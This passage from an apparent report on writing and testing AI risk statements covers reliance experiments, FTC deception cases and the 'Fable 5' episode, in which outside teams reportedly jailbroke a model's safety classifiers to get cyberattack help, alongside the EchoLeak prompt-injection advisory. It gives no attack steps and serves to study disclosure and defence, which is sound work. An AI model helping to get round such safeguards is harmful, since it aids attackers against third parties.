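Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an initial decision may also reduce over-reliance, because people have already thought about the case when the advice arrives. Users of Outbox Check wouldn't read every email first, so they would probably rely on it more than the test suggests. Only four of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed gave the advice from the start. A team testing a safeguard should add a second group that sees the verdict immediately and can either accept it or spend half a minute opening the email. The team should report the share of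 missed leaks that this group sends unopened.

RAIR and RSR also treat all mistakes as equally bad. Guo and colleagues let researchers count a leak as worse than a delay, but the team must then decide how much worse, which will differ between a florist and a law firm. *R* is also difficult to estimate. If every email in the test is unique, the calculation can count coincidences as patterns that a reader should have noticed, so Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits for *R*. A team without a statistician could learn much of this by comparing results for emails with and without attachments.

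The two methods also treat bad luck differently. Suppose a reader trusts the check on a plain email, where it is usually right, but this time it misses something. By Schemmer's definition, the reader has over-relied. Guo and colleagues would call this a sensible decision that turned out badly, because they distinguish judging strategies from judging outcomes, a distinction they credit to Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). For a risk statement, it is better to judge readers' strategies, since no wording can identify in advance which plain email the check will miss.

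### How many readers the test needs

To detect a fall in over-reliance from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of readers per draft is roughly

*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a test of two equally good drafts would report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. For a fall from 40% to 30%, *n* is 356, or 712 people for both drafts. Larger effects need far fewer. A rise from 25% to 50%, which is what Knapp and colleagues expected for their revised sheet, takes 58 per draft.

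A sample of 356 readers per draft is enough only if each reader contributes one decision that counts. RSR counts only people whose initial decision was right. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about 55% of initial decisions were right, so a team using RSR might have to recruit nearly 650 people per draft.

The team needs fewer readers if it shows each one several misses, but the number doesn't fall in proportion, because a cautious reader tends to be cautious every time. With *m* misses per reader and a correlation of *ρ* between one person's decisions, the team needs 356 × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)/*m* readers per draft. With four misses and an assumed correlation of 0.3, that is about 170 readers, compared with 89 if each person's decisions were uncorrelated.

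### When the easier draft loses

Suppose the team first runs a comprehension test that asks only about the failure rate. Of 20 readers, 19 can work out from Draft A that about eight leaks in 100 get through. Only 15 can work this out from Draft B, because some mistake its 30% figure for the check's own miss rate. By the medicine standard, Draft A passes and Draft B fails. Yet in the reliance test, readers of Draft A accept 40% of the check's mistakes, compared with 30% for readers of Draft B.

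Draft A is easy to understand because it contains only one fact, but that fact doesn't help readers decide which emails to open. A reader who confuses the percentages in Draft B may still remember to check attachments. Developers should revise Draft B, perhaps by putting the advice first and the comparison last, and test it again.

The question about the contract would have revealed Draft A's weakness, but even a good answer shows only what readers intend to do. People can know about a failure and still behave as before, as readers of the banner about flattering chatbots apparently did. If the team can run only one of the tests, it should use the comprehension test to find bad sentences, but it should not treat a pass as evidence of safer use.

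### How such tests mislead

Paid testers lose little when they are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues paid theirs €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision, so getting all 16 right earned less than €2 extra. A person whose own client list might leak has a much better reason to open the attachment, but has other work to do and may be in more of a hurry. It is hard to know which matters more, but a developer can find out by showing each draft to a random half of a small group of real users before the general release and counting how often they open attachments.

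Failures are also much more frequent in tests than in real use. The AI that Schemmer and colleagues used was right 86% of the time, but they chose the cases so that participants saw it fail in half of them. People who repeatedly see failures may react to them and forget the statement. A team can limit this by giving no feedback during the test and placing a single miss near the end of a long run of correct verdicts.

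Frequent failures can even reverse the conclusion. According to Schemmer and colleagues, people improve on the AI's decisions only if

RSR × *IA* > (1 − RAIR) × *CA*

where *IA* is the number of cases in which the person was right at first and the AI wrong, and *CA* the number in which it was the other way round. With Draft B, readers correct 0.7 × 40 = 28 of the check's mistakes and wrongly overrule it 0.2 × 60 = 12 times. But if the check were wrong in only five of every 100 disagreements, as might happen in ordinary use, they would correct 3.5 mistakes and introduce 19. Unless the corrected mistakes were much more serious, users would do better to leave most emails to the check. The team should therefore recalculate its results with realistic frequencies before deciding how much checking to recommend.

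Experts are poor substitutes for ordinary users. The medicine guideline excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists from leaflet tests, and recommends including people who find written information difficult. A developer testing a consumer notice should likewise exclude its own engineers and security researchers. Researchers more often make the opposite mistake of testing everything on novices. A statement about a coding agent should be tested on programmers, and one for company administrators should be tested on administrators.

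It is unclear whether any AI developer has published such a test of its own risk statements. Anthropic's study of auto mode measured how people respond to permission prompts, not how they read the company's claims about the check. The study involved 1,053 testers, so a developer of Anthropic's size could find the 712 readers needed to compare two drafts.

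## Checking the statement against rules on deceptive claims

Tests on readers can also help developers comply with the law, because US rules on deceptive claims depend on what people take a statement to mean. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, still uses a test it set out in 1983. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and if the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do (FTC, 1983). Leaving something out can be deceptive in the same way. The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim misled anyone.

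The FTC judges the overall or "net" impression, so an accurate paragraph may not make up for a false headline. If reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false reading, even if it is the less common one. Misleading a significant minority is enough. In the invented test of Outbox Check, five of the 20 readers couldn't work out the miss rate from Draft B. If they had concluded that the check missed fewer leaks than it does, the company would have had a legal problem.

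A safeguard's failure rate will nearly always be material, since the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. The FTC allows puffery, which is exaggeration that nobody takes seriously, but it rejected that defence from a company that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle". "Our most robust model to date" is even less likely to count as puffery, because a test can show whether it is true.

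Omitting information is not always deceptive, even when the information would help people, so a developer that makes no claim about how well a safeguard works may have no duty under this test to publish a miss rate. But offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, and a claim about the safeguard's benefits can create expectations that the developer has to correct.

### Evidence first, caveats second

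An advertiser also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC (1984) requires a "reasonable basis", and the amount of evidence required depends partly on what experts would expect, what the evidence would cost and how much harm a false claim would do. A company that writes "tests show" must have tests that support the claim. The FTC's *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (2024) warns that testing after making the claim isn't enough. Later evidence can persuade the agency not to bring a case, but it doesn't remove the violation.

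According to the FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013), a disclosure can qualify a claim to prevent a misleading impression, but it can't cure a false one. If the disclosure contradicts the claim, the company has to change the claim. The US advertising industry's own review body applies the same rule, although the line between clarifying and contradicting can be unclear, according to Mondaq's *A New NAD Case Reveals Limitations on Disclosure Use*. In the case the article covers, a company claimed to be "No. 1" in sales and used a disclosure to try to limit the claim to certain sales channels. The reviewers found that the main message was about overall sales, so the disclosure contradicted it.

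### Workado and the wrong test population

Workado, a small Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. From 2022 to 2024, it advertised the tool mainly to marketers, students and other writers. Workado claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, however, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it was good at classifying academic text. The *Complaint* alleges that Workado took the 98.3% figure from the students' published results and never tested the tool on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

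The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. These figures were available in the same place where Workado found the 98.3% figure.

The FTC's April 2025 announcement confused the two lower figures. It called 53% the "accuracy rate" and compared the tool to a coin toss, but 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the tool caught, and it missed the other 46.8%. If half the test passages were AI-written and the 74.5% overall accuracy came from the same test, the tool must have classified about 95.8% of the human passages correctly, because (53.2 + 95.8)/2 = 74.5. It would then have wrongly accused about 4% of the human writers, compared with half for a coin toss. The evidence still fell far short of Workado's claim, but this difference would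 matter to a student worried about a false accusation.

The final order, which the FTC issued on August 21, 2025, forbids Workado to make claims about how well such tools work without reliable evidence. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires the company to have that evidence each time it makes the claim, and to keep, among other things:

- the test data and where it came from
- the reasons for choosing the method and the metric
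- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- an explanation of why the test data suits the expected uses
- any evidence that calls the claim into question

Workado also had to email its subscribers about the settlement, in which it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require independent testing, but the agency declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient.

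For an AI safeguard, the rule is to quote a failure rate only for the kind of use that the test covered. Developers who build on someone else's model are especially likely to break this rule. For example, a company might build a coding product on Fable 5.1 without injection probes but advertise the 2.05% attack success rate that Anthropic reported with the probes in place. Like Workado, it would be quoting a real result for a different product.

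### Evolv and the two error rates

Evolv sells AI-powered scanners that screen people for weapons as they walk through. The FTC alleged that the company claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, not flag harmless belongings, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, the scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%, which would mean 500 needless searches for every 1,000 unarmed students.

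So the scanner could be either convenient or more sensitive, but the advertising claimed it was both at once. A developer should report the miss rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting. An advertisement for auto mode, for example, could combine the 6.6% miss rate of its fast first filter with the 0.4% false alarm rate of the full check, which missed far more. Both figures are accurate, but auto mode doesn't achieve them at the same time.

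Evolv had also advertised validation by a "fully independent" third party. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the company had helped design the experiment, worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at their conferences. AI developers often pay outside firms to attack their safeguards. This is acceptable, but a statement that mentions an outside test should disclose who paid for it, and whether the developer chose the attacks or could edit the results.

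### IntelliVision, Pieces and undefined terms

The FTC challenged four claims by IntelliVision, which makes face recognition software for home security systems. The company wrote that its software was among the most accurate on the market, had "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on millions of faces and could not be fooled with a photo or video.

The software wasn't among the hundred most accurate that the US standards agency NIST had tested, and its error rates differed by sex and race. The millions of faces were images of about 100,000 people, plus variants that the company had generated from them. The company had too little evidence for its categorical claim about photos and videos.

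The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains why the bias claim was deceptive, even though people disagree about what "bias" means. IntelliVision could have defined the term. Because it didn't, it had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates across groups.

The same reasoning applies to "attempt", "blocked" and "critical severity". A developer that leaves these terms undefined is responsible for whatever a reasonable reader assumes they mean. Testers who attack 72 scenarios ten times each can truthfully report 720 attempts, but a developer that presents these as 720 different attacks has made much the same mistake as IntelliVision made with its inflated face count.

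In 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over a published failure rate. Pieces sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. The attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate, so the case doesn't establish the true rate.

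By the 3/*n* rule, a company would have to check about 300,000 independent outputs without finding a severe error to support a severe error rate of "less than one in 100,000" at 95% confidence. The rate is also hard to interpret without a unit. If it counted errors per statement, and a summary contained 50 statements (an invented figure), as many as one summary in 2,000 could have a severe error.

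Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the agreement requires Pieces to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces must also tell hospital staff how far to rely on the product, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*. This is unusually close to a legal requirement to support appropriate reliance. The company had marketed the software as doing paperwork for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", which does little to encourage them to check it.

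### Tesla and the name as a claim

A developer can make a deceptive claim without giving any number. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department alleged that the cars couldn't operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements ran or later.

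An administrative law judge agreed in 2025, finding that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without constant human attention (quoted in *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags “autopilot” as misleading*). The judge also said the name "Autopilot" follows "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026).

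The department adopted these findings on December 16, 2025, but softened the judge's proposed penalty, a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. It instead gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot". Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and kept both licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*.

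The decision is consistent with the surveys in which many drivers thought "Autopilot" let them take their hands off the wheel. An AI developer should therefore treat a feature's name as part of the risk statement and test it on people who have read nothing else about the feature. If they conclude from the name that nobody needs to watch the agent, users may do the same before they read an accurate failure rate in the documentation.

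### US enforcement in late 2026

The FTC has continued to act on accuracy claims since the change of administration. In late 2024, when Democrats had the majority, its commissioners voted 5–0 to act against Evolv and IntelliVision. Ferguson, a Republican who later became chair, supported both cases. Three Republican commissioners then approved the Workado order unanimously. The agency has become more lenient elsewhere. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, but that case was about what customers might do with the tool, not the accuracy of a performance claim.

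The federal penalties are modest. Workado paid nothing, although each violation of the FTC's order could cost it up to $53,088. In 2021, the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from using one of its main powers to recover money for past violations. Ferguson thought that even letting some schools cancel their Evolv contracts was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority. For a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic, a forced correction would probably do more damage than a fine.

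Texas and California also brought cases, and Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) lists state attorneys general and class-action lawyers alongside the FTC as paying close attention to online disclosures. The three FTC cases ended in settlements, so they are a better guide to what regulators will challenge than to what a court would decide.

### Testing "blocks over 99% of attempts"

When Fable 5 returned to the market, its new classifier blocked one known bypass in over 99% of cases. Suppose a developer shortened a similar result to "blocks over 99% of attempts" on a product page. Readers could reasonably interpret this claim in several ways.

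| Possible reading | Evidence the developer would need |
|---|---|
| It blocks 99% of attempts that use one known technique | A large test of that technique |
| It blocks 99% of all attack attempts | A test on a wide range of current attacks, including adaptive ones |
| It stops 99% of attackers | Per-scenario results after many attempts |
| It catches 99% of harmful requests in ordinary use | A labelled sample of real traffic |

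The developer has evidence for only one of these readings. The reading about attackers is probably false, because if 1% of attempts succeed independently of each other, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. The claim is also material, since it concerns safety. It would therefore fail the FTC's test, even though it came from an accurate result.

Even the narrow reading needs enough data to support it. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* advises that tests should fit the specific claim and be statistically significant at the 95% level. With no misses, the developer would need 299 independent attempts to show that the miss rate is below 1%. With 1,000 attempts, it could have up to four misses and still show this. Eight misses in 1,000 would give an observed success rate of 99.2%, but the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%, so the result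 would support "about 99%" but not "over 99%".

An asterisk leading to "tested against one known technique" probably wouldn't fix the claim. The main message is about attempts in general, so the note takes most of it back, much like the limit on the "No. 1" sales claim. It would be safer to put the limit into the sentence:

> In October, we tried one known bypass 1,000 times, and the classifier blocked 996 attempts. We have not measured how well it blocks new techniques.

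A marketing department may find this disappointing. If the developer wants to make the broader claim, it has to run the broader test.

### Whether a system card can correct a launch post

Developers often make a bold claim in a launch post and put its limits in a system card of several hundred pages. The FTC's past decisions suggest that disclosing limits this way usually won't correct a misleading claim. In a case against Litton, which made microwave ovens, the headline misdescribed who had taken part in a survey of technicians. The fine print disclosed that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorised, a detail comparable to the test population behind a safety claim, but the FTC found the disclosure inadequate.

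A general disclaimer doesn't correct a misleading claim. Advertisements for Listerine said the mouthwash wouldn't absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer of them. The FTC decided that the concession didn't correct the false message. A developer that says "no safeguard is perfect" and then gives an inflated success rate makes the same kind of statement.

The FTC has made exceptions. It accepted a possibly misleading headline for a contest because people had to read the text below it to enter. It also accepted fine print in another part of the Litton advertisement, where the qualification had only limited relevance. The FTC also judges a claim by its intended audience, so a technical claim might be acceptable in a post for security engineers, who can be expected to open the system card, even if it would not be acceptable in a post for consumers.

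The Fable 5 launch is a hard case. In the launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a classifier triggered, but it mentioned the invisible safeguard only in the system card. Read literally, the promise covered only the classifiers. The legal question would be whether a reasonable reader took it to mean that Fable 5 had no hidden safeguards, and whether that mattered to the decision to use the model. The complaints that followed suggest that it mattered to AI researchers.

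A link can provide details if the main claim is already fair. FTC staff recommend placing the link next to the claim, giving it a label that describes what the reader will find, and linking straight to the relevant passage. "Auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands in tests" would be a better label than "Learn more", and some readers would get what they needed without clicking. The staff also advise checking how many people click. They say a company shouldn't run an advertisement on a platform that has no room for a necessary disclosure.

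### Duties to disclose in Europe and California

The US deception test mostly limits what developers may claim. Some newer laws also require developers to disclose information, but these laws cover fewer products than one might expect.

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 9 requires the provider to take measures against risk in roughly the order that Guide 51 recommends, from design down to information and training, and then to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 13 requires instructions that give the system's tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them, so giving only the 98% figure would not be enough.

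These articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. Under the postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, they apply by December 2, 2027 at the latest to uses such as hiring, and by August 2, 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A general coding agent usually isn't a high-risk system, so its developer may never have to follow them, but Article 13 is still a good template for the documentation.

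The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to cover an agent that people install on their computers, because it applies to software as well as devices. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers will have to tell users about the product's security properties and any known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could create significant cybersecurity risks. The risk that someone hides instructions in a file that a coding agent reads seems an obvious example. The act doesn't require manufacturers to disclose an attack success rate.

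European consumer law resembles the FTC's test. Under the EU directive on unfair commercial practices, even factually correct information can be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a decision. Hiding important information or providing it too late can also be misleading. Since April 2025, the UK has had similar rules in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court, a much larger potential penalty than Workado faced. These rules protect consumers, whereas the US and Texas cases also involved schools and hospitals as customers.

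California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, for example by helping with biological weapons. Large developers can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

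The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Without this exemption, developers would have a reason not to correct themselves, as Anthropic did when it later raised its February risk rating after discovering the missing bioweapon filters. A developer can use the exemption much more easily if it kept a record of what it knew when it chose the label. Anthropic has no numerical definition of "very low", so it would be hard for anyone to prove the label false, which gives developers an incentive to stay vague.

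### Risk factors in a share offering

Anthropic's filing for a share offering in October 2026 introduced another kind of risk language. US securities rules require a company selling shares to the public to describe the material factors that make the investment risky, and investors can sue if the document misleads them. Because omitting a risk can be expensive and adding one has almost no downside, companies tend to list nearly everything that might go wrong. They usually write that each risk "could" or "may" happen and seldom give a rate.

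These risk factors describe failure more bluntly than a launch post but less precisely than a system card. They also concern harm to shareholders. If an agent deletes a programmer's only copy of a project, the loss may be too small to mention to investors even if it is ruinous for the programmer. Users shouldn't expect a prospectus to explain which tasks need supervision.

Saying that something "could" happen may also be deceptive if it already has. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over security risks that its filings had presented as hypothetical. The investors alleged that Alphabet already knew of a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. A warning that someone "could" get around an AI developer's safeguards raises the same problem if someone already has. After the bypass that led to the export controls on Fable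 5, the accurate wording for Anthropic is that people "have" gotten around its safeguards.

Lawyers, journalists and regulators can also compare what a company tells investors with what it tells customers. An investor may read that safeguards can fail and harm users, while a customer reads a claim like Anthropic's about actions in auto mode, that "risky ones are blocked". The two audiences need different details, but a developer should be able to show each statement to the other audience without embarrassment.

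### Whether candour raises legal exposure

A company's lawyers may still prefer to publish no failure rate, because a general statement such as "We take safety seriously" avoids two risks. Every failure rate is a factual claim that needs evidence, and Texas could challenge Pieces' rate only because Pieces had published one. An injured customer might also quote an admitted miss rate to show that the developer knew about a defect.

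However, none of the five companies was accused of deception for admitting a failure. Workado, Evolv and IntelliVision allegedly claimed more than they could support, Pieces couldn't satisfy Texas that its rate was accurate, and Tesla overstated its features in the names it chose. Five cases are a small sample, and because they are all about deception, they don't show how a court would treat an admitted miss rate in a suit over an injury. In such a suit, the admission might prove that the developer knew of the danger, but a clear warning might also show that the developer told the customer about it.

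Being specific and candid about a safeguard's failures should lower the risk of deceiving users. "Missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands in our test" is easier to support than "highly accurate", because it leaves less room for interpretation. It also corrects the impression that the safeguard is nearly perfect, which its name or a smooth demonstration can create.

The worst combination is a system card that discloses a safety feature's miss rate and a boastful launch post that omits it. The FTC presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the information to evaluate the product. Together, the two documents prove that the developer knew the miss rate and chose to leave it out of the post.

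A published rate creates a continuing obligation, because a product page repeats its claim to every new visitor. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* interprets the order as requiring Workado to repeat its tests every time it makes a claim. The order's wording is a little looser, since it requires evidence that is recent enough by the standards of the field. But evidence for a safeguard that people are actively trying to defeat can go out of date within hours. A developer that learns of a working bypass and leaves "blocks over 99%" on its website no longer has a reasonable basis for the claim.

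## Revising the statement after a safeguard fails

For decades, software companies have published security advisories to correct what they say about a product after someone breaks it. An advisory usually lists the affected versions, a severity score, a workaround, a fix, the finder's name and the date. AI developers can copy much of this format. Deciding what counts as a flaw is harder for them, because a safeguard with a published miss rate of 11% is working as described when it misses one case in nine.

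### What a security advisory tells people

Administrators check the notice's list of affected versions to see whether they have the problem, and use the severity score to decide how soon to deal with it. The workaround, such as switching off one feature, protects people who can't install the fix yet. Crediting the finder gives people a reason to report flaws instead of selling them. The date and revision history show whether the notice is still current.

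The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how companies should receive reports of flaws and publish advisories. It supports coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately, the company investigates and prepares a fix, and both publish at an agreed time. Finders often set a deadline so that the company can't stall. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days.

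Most advisories also carry a CVE identifier, a number from a public register of software flaws that dates from 1999. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool that let attackers take over servers, is CVE-2021-44228. With this number, an administrator can see that notices from 50 software companies all concern the same flaw.

The severity score usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), now in version 4.0. The scorer answers fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the system, how hard the attack is, and how far it would expose data, alter it or stop the system working. The answers produce a base score from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or higher is "critical". Advisories normally print the answers in a short code beside the score, so anyone can dispute a particular answer. Further questions adjust the score for whether attackers already use the flaw and how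 important the reader's own systems are.

Many people stop at the CVSS base score, which measures how bad a flaw could be, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. Version 4.0 labels such scores "CVSS-B" to discourage this. Scorers also disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 59 users of the previous version to rate flaws they had rated before, and 68% gave different severity ratings.

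CVSS suits some AI failures quite well. In June 2025, Microsoft published an advisory for EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that could have leaked company data. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number and a score of 9.3, and told customers they didn't need to install anything because it had already fixed its servers. But CVSS suits jailbreaks badly, because someone who tricks a model into helping with a cyberattack hasn't exposed the developer's data or stopped its service. The attack harms someone else, so a very dangerous jailbreak could get a CVSS score near zero.

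### A boundary or a defence in depth

A company can say that a safeguard has failed only if it has already said what the safeguard was supposed to do. Microsoft does this for Windows in its published servicing criteria, which describe security boundaries between areas with different levels of trust, such as the core of the operating system and ordinary programs. If someone finds a sufficiently severe way across a boundary, Microsoft intends to fix it with a security update.

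A defence in depth is an extra layer of security that makes attacks harder but has known limits. One example is User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for permission before a program changes the system. If someone finds a way around such a layer, Microsoft may fix it in a later version of Windows, or not at all. Microsoft reasons that getting past the layer does little harm alone, because the attacker still has to cross a security boundary.

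By this standard, a classifier is a defence in depth, because developers know it will miss things and can't promise otherwise. Auto mode resembles User Account Control in both purpose and status. An agent's sandbox, a deny rule and most Lockdown Mode restrictions are closer to boundaries, because ordinary software enforces them and any way past them is a bug that someone can fix.

Anthropic describes Fable 5's safeguards as defence in depth, meaning several imperfect layers that together make the model very hard to misuse. Microsoft can tolerate flaws in its extra layers because they are backed by a security boundary, but Fable 5's classifiers are backed by the model's own refusals and the monitoring of its users, which can also fail. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners. Anthropic could release Fable 5 to everyone only because of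 the safeguards, so it was relying on them as a boundary even though they were less reliable than one.

A developer should probably say that it expects small bypasses and will fix them when it can, but that it will treat any bypass that gives access to the model's most dangerous abilities as a serious failure of the safeguard. It has to define which bypasses belong in each category before the first one happens, because afterwards people will suspect it of choosing the convenient answer.

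### The Fable 5 episode

In its June 9 launch post, Anthropic wrote that it had made Fable 5 "safe for general use". One outside partner had sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. The same day, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute wrote that his team had gotten malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days of work, the team could sometimes use the jailbreak to get the model through several steps of an attack, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The two results are compatible if the institute's technique was new.

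A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic found some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. The company said a true jailbreak must bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. That definition is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing in the launch post than in a reply to a reporter asking about an alleged failure.

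Amazon's researchers then got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have withheld. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on June 11, according to several media reports summarized in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The next day the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026) requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The company couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

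The two sides disagreed about how severe the bypass was and how Anthropic had responded. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, nobody in the industry could release a new one.

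Officials described a much worse problem, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. CyberScoop reports that the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave it 90 minutes to pull the model without providing any details.

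Anthropic has better public evidence about the Amazon bypass than officials do. After reviewing Amazon's report with the company and the government for two weeks, Anthropic named three weaker models that found the same flaws. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of them, which its first statement had left out. All eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Outsiders with access to Amazon's report could repeat that test, but officials published nothing to support the claim about full cyber abilities.

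But the government's wider worry was reasonable. The British result suggests that a skilled team could get further than Amazon apparently did, and officials had no way to know on June 12 who else had such a team. Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the bypass, though the evidence was unclear. Anthropic judged the bypass by what an attacker gained from it, while the officials seem to have judged it by whether the safeguard had held. They were treating one of several layers of defence as a barrier that should never fail, a mistake partly encouraged by the words "safe for general use".

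The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that the department can reimpose the controls if the company doesn't comply. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributing the decision to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. His explanation leaves unclear whether the new classifier or the review of Amazon's evidence changed the government's mind.

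The head of the security company ThreatLocker, quoted in Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), did not think the export controls had protected anyone, saying they restricted only organisations that needed to test their own systems.

### What Anthropic said before and after

| | Launch post, June 9 | Return post, June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreaks | No plain warning in the main text | Anthropic expects many minor ones and some narrow harmful ones |
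| Universal jailbreaks | Outside testers found none, but the UK institute made progress towards one | Nobody has discovered one, and testing continues |
| What the safeguards block | Requests in broad areas such as cybersecurity | Harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a margin of probably harmless ones |
| Cost to honest users | Safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions | More harmless coding and debugging requests blocked, with no new rate |

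The later statement is more useful in most ways. It explains that bypasses vary in scope and describes what happens in the remaining fraction of a percent, when the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also acknowledges the fix's drawbacks. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic wrote that it had made the limits clear at launch, but the only plain warning in the main text of the launch post was about universal jailbreaks. By Anthropic's account, the bypass that led to the model being taken off the market was not universal.

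The return post is worse than the launch post in one respect, because its main text no longer mentions the British progress towards a universal jailbreak. That was the launch post's most informative point about limits. A revised statement should repeat the weaknesses disclosed earlier or, if the developer has fixed them, say so.

In a follow-up post, Anthropic listed the kinds of request that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. Such a list lets outsiders tell a failed safeguard from a permitted use. The rules on what to block can also change. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's system card. Some requests that counted as bypasses in June may therefore be ordinary use of the newer model. A developer that changes these rules should announce a change of policy, or a fall in reported bypasses will look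 like better security.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

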